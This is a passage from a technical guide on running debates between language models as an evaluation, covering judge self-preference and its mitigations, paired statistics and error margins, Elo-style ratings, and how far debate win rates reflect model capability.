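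None of these experiments used debates, which give a judge more material to assess than a single blog post does. Their results vary too much to predict how showing names would affect a particular contest. It is safest to hide names in the main contest and run the label test separately if the reader will want to know whether reputation affects the judge.

### The restyling test

If a judge still favours models from its own family when the debaters' names are hidden, the experimenter can have a third model rewrite both debaters' speeches in the same style. The judge then reads the original and rewritten versions in separate conversations. If the family's advantage is smaller in the rewritten versions, this suggests that the judge was responding to style.

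*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) started with a much smaller change. Five models answered questions about long texts and judged one another's answers. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges became less likely to recognise the answer as theirs, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The swap had less effect on judges comparing answers by two other models, and people rated 500 original and altered answers as equal in quality. The verdicts therefore changed mainly because the swap disguised the author.

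A fuller disguise increased self-preference instead of reducing it. Each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judges chose the one they agreed with.

This problem affects balanced debates less. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that judges kept their original stance whichever models were debating, but swapping sides cancels out any advantage this gives either model. Beliefs that a judge shares with one debater about smaller points, such as the treaty date, can still help that debater because the models choose their own evidence.

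Rewriting can also remove some of what the contest is meant to measure. The third model may correct an error, soften an accusation or turn a concession into a vague remark. It may shorten one debater's speeches more than the other's, or make a confusing argument clear. Clarity is a debating skill, so A might lose its lead after rewriting because it no longer gets credit for writing well. The third model needs to come from a family that supplies neither debaters nor judges, or it could give every speech a style that one of the judges prefers.

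Several precautions reduce the damage from rewriting. The model should rewrite a whole transcript at once, so that rebuttals still match the speeches they answer. Quotations from a source text, numbers and concessions must stay unchanged, and each speech should stay roughly the same length. Someone should compare a sample of the rewritten transcripts with the originals, claim by claim. If the judge's software reports token probabilities, the experimenter can also check whether both debaters' speeches have become equally predictable to the judge.

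Outside judges should read both versions too, because a change in their verdicts shows that rewriting altered more than the family's style. In the earlier example, suppose rewriting lowers A's win rate from 62% to 57% with A-family judges and from 55% to 54% with outside judges. The gap between the two groups of judges narrows from 7 points to 3, so style probably accounted for about 4 points. The other 3 could come from shared knowledge and errors, or from traces of style that survived the rewriting.

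### Excluding families and mixing panels

The simplest remedy is to use no judge from either debater's family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for judging only, but warns that some bias may remain because developers train their models on overlapping text. A judge may even have been trained on a debater's output. Ko and colleagues built a system that can help detect this. It identified the right source every time in their tests on models trained to imitate another model's output.

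Exclusion also has a drawback in a tournament. If models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete, excluding all three families as judges may leave only weaker ones. The experimenter can instead exclude only the two families that are debating, so that Google's model judges OpenAI against Anthropic, for example. Each pair then faces a different judge, and a model may rank higher because its matches had judges that favoured it.

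A mixed panel includes judges from both debaters' families and is meant to balance their biases. In the example, averaging the three groups gives A 55.7%, close to the outside judges' 55%. The biases nearly cancel because they are similar in size, at 7 and 5 points, but often they differ more. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own answers by 2.94 places and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.65, so a panel with one of each would lean towards OpenAI's model. A panel with a judge from only one debater's family is riskier still. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge from a candidate's family gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

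A majority vote may add little when the panel has one judge from each debater's family and one outside judge, because the outside judge decides whenever the two family judges disagree. In the 400 debates above, the outside judge would settle all 60 disputed cases, so the panel would be no fairer on those than that judge alone.

Larger panels have a further limit, because judges from different developers still make some of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated judges are worth, where $\rho$ is the average correlation:

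$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times0.21} \approx 3.5$$

At the same correlation, three judges provide about as much information as 2.1 independent ones, and no number of judges can match five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among accurate frontier judges, including those from different developers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, treating the judges as independent made one system look significantly better when the evidence didn't support it.

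Having the judge reason longer before its verdict is another possible remedy, but the evidence conflicts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit once they compared judges' verdicts on their own wrong answers with verdicts on other models' wrong answers.

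No combination of model judges can reveal a preference they all share. If every judge learned to like tidy, confident speeches and A writes more of them, A's win rate would rise by a similar amount in every row of the judge-by-debater table. Most of the extra wins would be among the 340 debates where the family judges agreed, so people should read a random sample of those as well as the 60 disputed ones.

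## Turning verdicts into win rates, ratings and error margins

The experimenter has to work out whether a lead of a few points could be luck. Two contests with the same number of debates can have quite different margins of error, depending on how often one model wins both debates in a side-swapped pair.

### The pair as the unit of analysis

The two debates in a pair share a question, so their results are related. If the question favors one side, the models are likely to win one debate each, while a large skill gap may let one model win both. The usual formula for a percentage's margin of error assumes unrelated results, so its margin can be too large or too small.

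The remedy is to give each pair a single score $s_i$: 1 if A wins both debates (a sweep), 0.5 if the models split them and 0 if B wins both. The balanced win rate is the average score, $\bar{s}$. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that average, depends on how much the scores vary across the $n$ pairs:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

Suppose A sweeps 40 of 100 pairs, B sweeps 15 and they split 45. A's balanced win rate is (40 + 22.5)/100, or 62.5%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 56% to 69%. The experimenter can also run a sign test, which ignores the splits. Its p-value, the probability that 55 tosses of a fair coin would divide at least as unevenly as 40 to 15, is about 0.001.

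Now suppose the same number of debates produces 18 sweeps for A, 7 for B and 75 splits.

| A sweeps | Split | B sweeps | A's win rate | Standard error from 100 pairs | Standard error from 200 "independent" debates | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 15 | 62.5% | 3.5 points | 3.4 points | p ≈ 0.001 |
| 18 | 75 | 7 | 55.5% | 2.4–2.5 points | 3.5 points | p ≈ 0.04 |

In the contest with 75 splits, the correct interval runs from about 51% to 60%. An experimenter who treated the 200 debates as independent would get 49% to 62% and might conclude that the models were evenly matched.

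The interval formula is unreliable when there are very few sweeps. When there are none, it wrongly gives an error of zero, so the sign test is safer. For the 6–0 result between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-7b in Moniri and colleagues' contest, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

### Extra judges, repeated debates and related questions

Adding judges doesn't increase the number of pairs. Judges of the same transcript tend to share mistakes, so the experimenter should combine their verdicts into one score per debate before scoring the pair. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges compared 100 pairs of responses, which gave 1,000 votes. When the researchers treated the votes as independent, the lead was 2.03 standard errors, just past the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With one observation per pair of responses, it was only 1.52.

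In the same study, a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Repeating a debate on the same question reduces the error margin, but less than adding a question does. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, attributes the noise in a model's score to the choice of questions and to variation in the answers to each question. Repeats reduce only the second. In one of Miller's examples, answering every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance. Miller also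 advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the models' behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

Questions can be related to one another too. If a contest asks five questions about each hidden story, a model that misreads a story may lose on all five. The experimenter should then add up the deviations from the average within each story before squaring them:

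$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $c$ is a story, or any other cluster of related questions. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one. Different wordings of a question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps them together, and cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

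Bootstrapping is another way to get an interval. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps every debate and verdict on each question it draws. It calculates the win rate for that sample, then repeats the draw and the calculation perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a plain win rate, this gives nearly the same answer as the formula, but it also works for ratings, which have no equally simple formula. If the questions come in clusters, the program should draw whole clusters instead of single questions.

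### How many debates to run

For independent debates, the number needed to show that a model's true win rate $p$ differs from 50% is roughly:

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 debates, and detecting one of 60% takes about 190. With only 50 debates, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way, so even a 30–20 result is compatible with equal models.

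For side-swapped pairs, the variance of the pair scores replaces $p(1-p)$, and $N$ becomes the number of pairs. Detecting a five-point lead takes about 390 pairs (780 debates) if the scores vary as much as in the contest with 45 splits, and about 190 pairs (380 debates) if they vary as little as in the contest with 75 splits. A trial with a few dozen pairs gives a rough idea of how much the scores will vary.

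Lopsided questions also push the win rate towards 50%, so it would be a mistake to choose them for this smaller error. Suppose A is better by 0.4 in log-odds. If both sides of every question are equally easy, A wins 60% of debates and the experimenter needs about 190 of them. If every question favours one side by 2.0 in log-odds, A's balanced win rate falls to 54% and the experimenter needs about 470.

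The experimenter should fix the number of debates in advance. If two models are equally good, an experimenter who tests for a winner after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the debates, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test at the end.

### From win rates to ratings

With two models, a rating only restates the win rate. With more, it puts the results of all the pairings on a single scale. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the Bradley-Terry prediction is:

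$$P(A\ \text{beats}\ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of A and B. If A leads by 190 points, it should win about 75% of the time. A win rate of 62.5% corresponds to a lead of about 89 points, and the ends of its interval, 56% and 69%, correspond to leads of about 39 and 142 points.

A program fits the ratings by first giving every model the same rating and predicting how many debates each should have won against the opponents it met. It then raises the ratings of models that won more than predicted, lowers those of models that won fewer, and repeats this until the predicted totals match the actual ones. The ratings also give expected win rates for models that never met. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each lead is 100 points, so A leads C by 200 points and should beat it about 76% of the time.

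Many chess ratings change after every game, which suits players whose skill changes over time. A fixed model version doesn't improve between debates, so it makes more sense to fit the ratings to all the results at once. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for Game Arena, a platform on which language models play board games, poker and negotiation games. Game Arena needs no judge because the rules of each game decide who won, but the ratings work the same way as they would for debates.

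Only differences between ratings are meaningful. When Game Arena grew from 23 models to 39, and eight of the original models were retested with new software, GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 to 284 although its own entry hadn't changed. A rating of 300 in one contest therefore can't be compared with a rating of 300 in another that has different entrants, questions or judges.

### Ties

When a judge calls a debate a tie, the simplest rule gives each model half a win. Dropping ties exaggerates the lead. If model A wins 40 debates, loses 15 and ties 45, its win rate is 62.5% if ties count as half wins and 73% if they are dropped. Those rates correspond to leads of 89 and 170 Elo points.

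Half wins are enough for ranking models, but they can't predict how often a tie will occur. An extension by the statistician Roger Davidson adds a tie parameter $\nu$, which Plomecka and colleagues used in their simulations:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in strength in log-odds. With $\nu = 0.35$, two equal models tie 15% of the time, and unequal models tie less often. The results should include the numbers of both ties and split pairs, whichever rule the experimenter chooses. A tie means the judge saw no winner in one debate, while a split can come from two emphatic verdicts for the easier side.

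### Which models should meet

Ratings can compare two models only if a chain of debates connects them. If OpenAI's models debate only each other, and so do Google's, the results don't measure the gap between the two groups. Even if the schedule connects them, the gap can't be estimated when one group wins every debate against the other, because it could be any size above some minimum. Ratings therefore require that, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win or tie against the other.

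Software can hide this problem. The program that schedules Game Arena's matches pulls every rating slightly towards the average, so it produces finite ratings even for a disconnected schedule. The experimenter should check the list of pairings as well as the ratings.

A round robin is always connected but expensive. Ten models have 45 pairings, so 100 side-swapped pairs for each would take 9,000 debates. Plomecka and colleagues save money by playing fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. After each batch of games, their program estimates its confidence in the order of two models:

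$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

In this formula, $d$ is the estimated difference in strength, $V$ is its variance, and $\Phi$ converts the ratio to a probability. Below 95% confidence, the program keeps the full target number of games for that pairing. At 98% it cuts the target to 78%, and at 99% to just under half. When seats matter, it plays both arrangements, starting each from the same deal of cards or other random setup. In the eight two-player games, the program played 126,084 games instead of 330,920.

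To check the method, the researchers replayed the results of a complete chess tournament among 18 models. The program used 24% of the games and ordered 98.9% of the pairings as the full tournament had, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. But its ratings were no more accurate, with a typical error of 36 points, compared with 34 for the even spread. The top two models were only about 7 points apart in the full tournament, with an interval from −62 to +67, and the program reversed them in 77.5% of the replays. This scheduling suits an experimenter who wants to rank many models, but the size of one particular lead is better measured by running more games between those two models.

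Game Arena also shows how the choice of unit affects the intervals. Counting each team game as four results gave an average interval 12.7 Elo points wide, compared with 13.8 when each game counted once. Resampling the two seat arrangements of a game together narrowed the intervals by about 12% in the negotiation game and 10% in poker, for the same reason that pairing helps in debates. Even after 147,015 games, only 11 of the 38 models could be separated from the model directly below them, so most single-place differences in the ranking mean little.

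### Testing many pairings at once

With ten equally good models and 45 pairings, tests at the 5% level will produce about two false winners on average. Holm's method guards against this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the smallest with 0.05/45, or 0.0011, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. The result with 40 sweeps to 15 has a p-value of 0.0010, so it would just pass as the smallest of 45. The 18 to 7 result would fail, as would the 6–0 result between the two Llama models if it had to pass first among the 36 pairings in that contest.

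Holm's method limits the chance of declaring even one false winner. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false winners among those declared, so it finds more real differences but also produces more false winners. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, offers both and applies them to every pairing. If an experimenter tests 45 pairings but corrects only for the five in the write-up, the correction leaves out 40 tests that could also have produced false winners.

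### Where one number misleads

The Bradley-Terry model gives each debater a single strength rating, so it can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. All three win half their debates and get the same rating, so the predicted win rate for every pairing is 50% instead of 60%. Such a cycle could arise if A is good at exposing invented evidence, which B uses and C doesn't.

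Many apparent cycles arise by chance. If three models are equally good and chance decides which comes out ahead in each pairing, they will form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle is convincing only if all three leads are larger than chance would explain. If the leading model in each pairing wins 60% of its debates, showing this takes roughly 190 independent debates per pairing.

Even without a cycle, the model with the best overall record can lose to the runner-up. Weights & Biases' *Introducing Eris v0.1* describes a debate tournament among ten models, all now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished first with 161 wins and 43 losses (79%), and GPT-4o second with 164 wins and 50 losses (77%). But GPT-4o won more of the debates between the two, so Claude must have done better against the other eight models.

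Neither result is firm. The two records differ by 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 4 points even if all the debates were independent. The tournament's 1,008 debates gave about 22 per pairing, and GPT-4o would have needed to win at least 17 of 22 for a significant result at the 5% level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the only judge. Self-preference could have helped it to first place, but would have worked against GPT-4o in their direct meetings, so it can't explain the result there. The tournament was presented as a proof of concept, with a warning against treating the ranking as definitive.

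When every pairing has the same number of debates, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the models by total wins, so a model can rank above one that beat it in their direct meetings. Someone choosing between two models should look at their direct meetings, if there are enough of them, while someone who expects a variety of opponents should give more weight to the overall rating. Both can use a table that gives the result and number of debates for every pairing.

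An average over different kinds of contest can also hide large differences. In Game Arena's first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost identical overall ratings, 247 and 243. But in their direct matches across four board games, Opus 5 won 54, lost 13 and drew one, while Sol won all eight chess games and led 118–82 at poker. An average over debates on law, science and ethics, or over true and false sides, could hide similar differences.

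### Estimating the effects of side, order and judge

The experimenter can add terms to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate them with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each verdict becomes one row of data:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\ \text{wins})}{P(B\ \text{wins})} = \theta_A-\theta_B+s\,x_{\text{side}}+o\,x_{\text{order}}+f\,x_{\text{family}}$$

The variable $x_{\text{side}}$ is +1 if A argues PRO and −1 if it argues CON, and $x_{\text{order}}$ is +1 if A speaks last and −1 if it speaks first. The family variable is +1 if only A comes from the judge's family, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The regression finds the skills $\theta$ and the effects $s$, $o$ and $f$ that best fit the verdicts.

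In the invented contest, A won 71% of debates as PRO speaking first, 87% as PRO speaking last, 25% as CON speaking first and 48% as CON speaking last. The log-odds are about 0.9, 1.9, −1.1 and −0.1, and their average, 0.4, is the skill gap. The average is 1.4 when A argues PRO and −0.6 when it argues CON, and half the difference gives a side effect of 1.0. Likewise, the average is 0.9 when A speaks last and −0.1 when it speaks first, so the order effect is 0.5. Regression can estimate the same three quantities when the four versions have unequal numbers of debates, but it can't separate side from order if PRO always opens.

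Giving each question its own side effect is more realistic than using a single side term, and with side-swapped pairs there is a shortcut. If the skill gap $d$ is the same on every question, the side effects cancel from the ratio of sweeps:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{pairs swept by A}}{\text{pairs swept by B}}$$

For 40 sweeps to 15, this gives 0.49 in log-odds, and for 18 to 7 it gives 0.47. On questions with equally easy sides, A would win about 62% of debates in either case. The two contests had balanced win rates of 62.5% and 55.5%, but the evidence points to nearly the same skill gap, with more lopsided questions in the contest that had 75 splits. The estimate from 25 sweeps is much less certain, with an interval from about 51% to 71%. (Ordinary regression with a separate term for each question would double $d$ here, so the experimenter should use the conditional version of logistic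 regression, which avoids this.)

Estimating the family effect requires judges from different families. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) added terms for position, length and family to a model of MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers and verdicts on them. Their family effect was 0.41, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% win rate. They argue, correctly, that more comparisons would only narrow the interval around a biased result, but they give no interval for the family effect and describe the verdicts as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 was the only judge, the data couldn't show whether OpenAI's models were better or the judge favoured them.

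Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for any fixed trait of the contestants. Suppose A always writes long speeches and B never does. Adding 0.3 to A's skill and subtracting 0.3 from the judge's liking for length leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so no number of debates can show which set of values is correct. In their tests, 26 times as many comparisons provided no extra information. Software still gives an answer because it assumes how skill and length are related. Presentation order doesn't have this problem, since the same two texts can appear in both orders. Measuring the effect of length requires showing the judge the same arguments in a long and a short version.

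Judges also differ in how strongly they respond to differences in quality, and some ranking methods give less weight to judges that seem insensitive. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can penalise a judge for position bias rather than insensitivity. When two answers are close in quality, a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time appears only 36% as sensitive as it is, even if the experimenter averages its verdicts over both orders. Estimating each judge's position effect together with its sensitivity corrects this. On MT-Bench, adding position effects moved GPT-4 above Claude v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes.

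Regression software's default standard errors assume that every row is independent. That assumption is wrong when each debate has several judges and each question has two debates, so the experimenter should cluster the standard errors by question or bootstrap whole questions.

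## What unequal win rates say about capability

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their debates, with sides and speaking order balanced, judges from outside both model families, and an uncertainty interval that excludes 50%. This result shows only that A wins more debates of this kind before these judges. Whether A is also the more capable model depends on what "capable" means and how closely debate results track other measures of capability.

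### Five abilities behind one win rate

Debating draws on at least five abilities, and an experimenter can test each of them without a debate.

| Ability | How it helps a debater | A test without a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Supplies facts the opponent can't match | Accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Reasoning | Builds a case without gaps | Accuracy on new maths and logic problems |
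| Rebuttal | Finds the flaw in the last speech | Finding errors planted in a set of speeches |
| Persuasive writing | Makes a case clear and convincing | Writing up a fixed list of points for judges to compare |
| Obedience to the task | Avoids refusals, concessions and overlong speeches | Counting broken rules |

If model A beats model B in 60% of debates, its lead is about 0.4 in log-odds. That lead might come from small advantages in knowledge and reasoning, worth 0.2 each, or from much more persuasive writing (+0.7) combined with weaker knowledge (−0.3). Both produce the same win rate, but a company that wants a model to answer factual questions should choose A in the first case and B in the second.

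The format affects how much each ability counts. Knowledge matters less when both debaters can quote from the same hidden text, and rebuttal matters less when the debate has only one round. Refusals can also make win rates unequal between models that argue equally well. If model B refuses one debate in ten and the rules count refusals as losses, model A wins 55% of debates even if the two split the rest evenly. B's refusals are a real difference between the products, but they aren't evidence that A reasons better.

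### Small gaps in a public ranking

The LLM Debate Benchmark ranks many recent models. Each debate lasts ten turns and runs twice so that the models can switch sides. A panel of three judges gives the verdicts, and the judges often disagreed about ties. In June 2026 the benchmark covered 683 topics, and its ratings came from 1,569 rated pairs of debates, about 2.3 per topic. The ratings predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September.

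The debate benchmark rates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 below its predecessor, GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 is ahead on a common measure of general capability, an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-5.5 may have improved at tasks such as coding and mathematics without becoming better at arguing about contested topics. The judges may also prefer GPT-5.4's style.

The order in the debate ranking may also be due to chance. Suppose each model's win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, as in the earlier example with 100 side-swapped pairs. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points, so each rating has a standard error of about 24 Elo points. The 95% interval for the difference between two such ratings then extends about 67 points either way. GPT-5.5's lower place counts as a real reversal only if that interval excludes zero. Checking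 whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is a cruder test, because two ratings can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little.

Comparing a model with itself, with and without reasoning, is more informative because the training data stay the same. Turning reasoning off lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's benchmark score by about 19 points and GPT-5.4's by about 55. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for 80% power.

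| Model | Points lost without reasoning | Expected wins for the reasoning version | Independent debates needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 53% | About 2,600 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 58% | About 310 |

The 1,569 pairs contain 3,138 debates across all the models. Measuring Sonnet's 19-point gap directly would therefore take most of those debates, and the gap could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's gap is more likely to be real.

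If reasoning really adds so little, there could be several explanations. Arguing about a motion may need less careful reasoning than solving a maths problem, and a model without hidden reasoning can still develop its case over several speeches. The judges may miss the improvement, and lopsided topics may hide part of it. If the topics favoured one side as strongly as the questions Carro and colleagues used, a 58% win rate would correspond to about 65% on evenly balanced topics. An experimenter could test the first explanation by having the two versions debate maths problems in front of a judge strong enough to follow them. If the gap widened, the original topics probably required little careful reasoning.

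These gaps also provide a rough scale for judging other results. If A leads B by 20 points on the same benchmark, its lead is about as large as the effect of a setting customers can often change themselves. A buyer might reasonably ignore that lead and choose the cheaper model.

### Debate wins and test scores

Cao and Zhao provide the most direct evidence that better models win more debates. They gave eleven models 50 questions as an ordinary test, and also had each model debate every other model on each question from both sides, which came to 1,000 debates per model. GPT-4o judged the debates. All the models are now old.

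| Model | Test accuracy | Debates won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 62.1% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 34.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 23.0% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.89. In 48 of the 55 pairs of models, the model with the higher test score also won more debates overall. Test scores are therefore a good guide to which of two models will do better in debates, at least when the models differ as much as these did.

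The match is weaker among models of similar strength. The rank correlation falls to 0.66 within the top six by accuracy and to 0.40 within the bottom five. These groups are too small to give precise correlations, but comparing models within them is more like comparing two frontier models. A contest that easily separates DeepSeek V3 from Mistral 7B may not reliably order two models with nearly equal test scores.

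Some of the mismatches probably come from the test rather than the debates. With 50 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered six fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o but won 40 more debates. Haiku may be better at arguing than at answering questions, as Cao and Zhao suggest, or GPT-4o may have been lucky with the questions. GPT-4o also judged the debates, and its fifth place gives no sign that it favoured itself, though only a second judge could rule this out.

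Knowing the answer should matter less in these debates than in a test, because the defender receives the official answer. Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when defending that answer. Cao and Zhao take this as evidence that the format reveals true competence. The result does show a large difference in arguing ability, since having the official answer did little to help Mistral 7B. But the judge rejected the official answer in 90% of these debates, so a high win rate in this contest doesn't measure how often a model is right.

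The same feature weakens their experiment on memorisation, in which training Llama 3.1 8B on the questions didn't help it win debates. The defender already has the memorised answer in its prompt, and the attacker has to argue against it. Against DeepSeek V3, the trained model won 13 of 50 debates as defender, up from 11 before training, and 3 of 50 as attacker, down from 6. The drop as attacker is only three debates, though Cao and Zhao call it substantial. The experiment shows that a model can't easily cheat in this format by memorising answers, but not that the format measures understanding.

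Cao and Zhao also point out that the results form a consistent order. If one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, the first usually beat the third as well, with one small exception among the 55 pairings. They therefore suggest placing a new model between a reference model it beats and one it loses to, since its capability should lie between theirs. This would require many fewer debates, but a consistent order doesn't show that the debates measure capability, since a judge that always chose the longer speech would also rank the models consistently, by length.

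Another contest used all 448 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and again produced a consistent order among five models. Llama 4 Scout won between 78% and 87% of its debates against each opponent, but it was also the judge. It may well have been the best debater, since it was newer than most of the others, but this contest can't separate its skill from any preference it had for its own arguments.

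### Whether weaker judges can rank stronger models

The case for using debates to compare capability would be much stronger if a weak judge could correctly rank models more capable than itself. Cao and Zhao ran the same four-model contest with seven judges. Six produced the same ranking, which was Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8×7B and Mistral 7B, from first to last. The exception was the judge that kept giving verdicts in the wrong format.

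The judges disagreed about the size of the gaps. Each debater had 300 debates per judge.

| Judge | Mistral Large wins | GPT-4o mini wins | Mistral 7B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 64% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 23% |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 59% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 67% | 63% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 54% | 42% |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked Mistral Large above Mistral 7B, but their win rates were only about 13 points apart (40 debates out of 300), compared with about 57 points when GPT-4o mini was the judge. Llama gave Mistral Large 167 wins and GPT-4o mini 162. After training on the test questions, it gave them 169 and 167. Differences this small could easily be chance, so both versions' agreement with the other judges on the order of the top two is weak evidence. These weaker judges could distinguish a strong debater from a very weak one, but couldn't distinguish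 between two strong debaters.

Cao and Zhao expect debates to remain useful even for superintelligent models, because a model's score depends on beating its opponents and so has no fixed ceiling. A judge can still impose a ceiling, because if it can't follow either model's best argument, its verdict will depend on what it can assess, such as clarity and confidence. Further improvements in reasoning would then have little effect on the win rate. One sign of this problem is a lead that grows steadily as the experimenter uses more capable judges.

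### A large lead on questions without answers

In Carro and colleagues' four-model contest, o3 finished well ahead in both formats, but the bottom two swapped places.

| Model | Rating, simultaneous | Rating, sequential | Expected wins for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +111 | +108 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +13 | +6 | 64% in both |
| GPT-4o | About −35 | −60 | 70% and 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | About −88 | −54 | 76% and 72% |

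A judge's preference for its own model family is unlikely to explain this lead, because the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku and any such preference should have helped Claude Sonnet 4. Factual knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because most questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who needs to pass. The most likely sources of the lead are reasoning, rebuttal and persuasive writing.

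The models ran at their default settings, and o3 was the only one that reasoned at length by default. Its lead may reflect the extra computation as much as the underlying model. A model designed for reasoning did argue more successfully about questions that have no correct answer, but a comparison with only four models and one judge can't show how often reasoning models will do so.

The same study gives a reason to distinguish winning from arguing well. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that each debater had written for and against the stance it favoured before the debate. The comparison used three arguments from each side on every question and hid which model had written them. GPT-5-chat generally preferred the arguments against the debater's favoured stance and rated them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. In the debates, however,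 models did better when they argued for the stance they favoured.

The arguments GPT-5-chat rated higher weren't the ones that won the debates Haiku judged. This may be because GPT-5-chat compared separate arguments on fixed criteria, while Haiku read whole debates and chose which stance was right. Haiku may also have shared the debaters' opinions, which would have made their favoured stances easier to defend. An experimenter who wants to know which model writes clearer or better-supported arguments should ask judges about those qualities directly.

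### Debating well without understanding

Some researchers doubt that good debating requires any understanding. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) compares the two using 51 debates, 38 between a person and a language model and 13 between two language models. In most of them, the language model followed a formal dialogue model, which is a set of rules about when a debater may assert, question, challenge or withdraw a claim. Participants found the language models persuasive and generally rated the debates satisfying.

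Five professional annotators then marked each argument. They recorded whether the speaker gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and consistent, and whether the speaker addressed counterarguments. They also scored each argument's strength and named a winner. Four other models did the same, and de Wynter and Yuan treated the models' agreement with the annotators as a test of comprehension.

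The models did badly on much of the annotation task. Their agreement with the annotators, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0 to about 0.6, while the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.86 on the questions about arguments. All four models said too often that a speaker had given no reasons. Their verdicts also matched their own scores less often than people's did. People named the debater they had scored higher as the winner in 73% of cases, compared with 55% for the models on average and only 35% for DeepSeek R1. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a system can hold a convincing debate without knowing what it is talking about.

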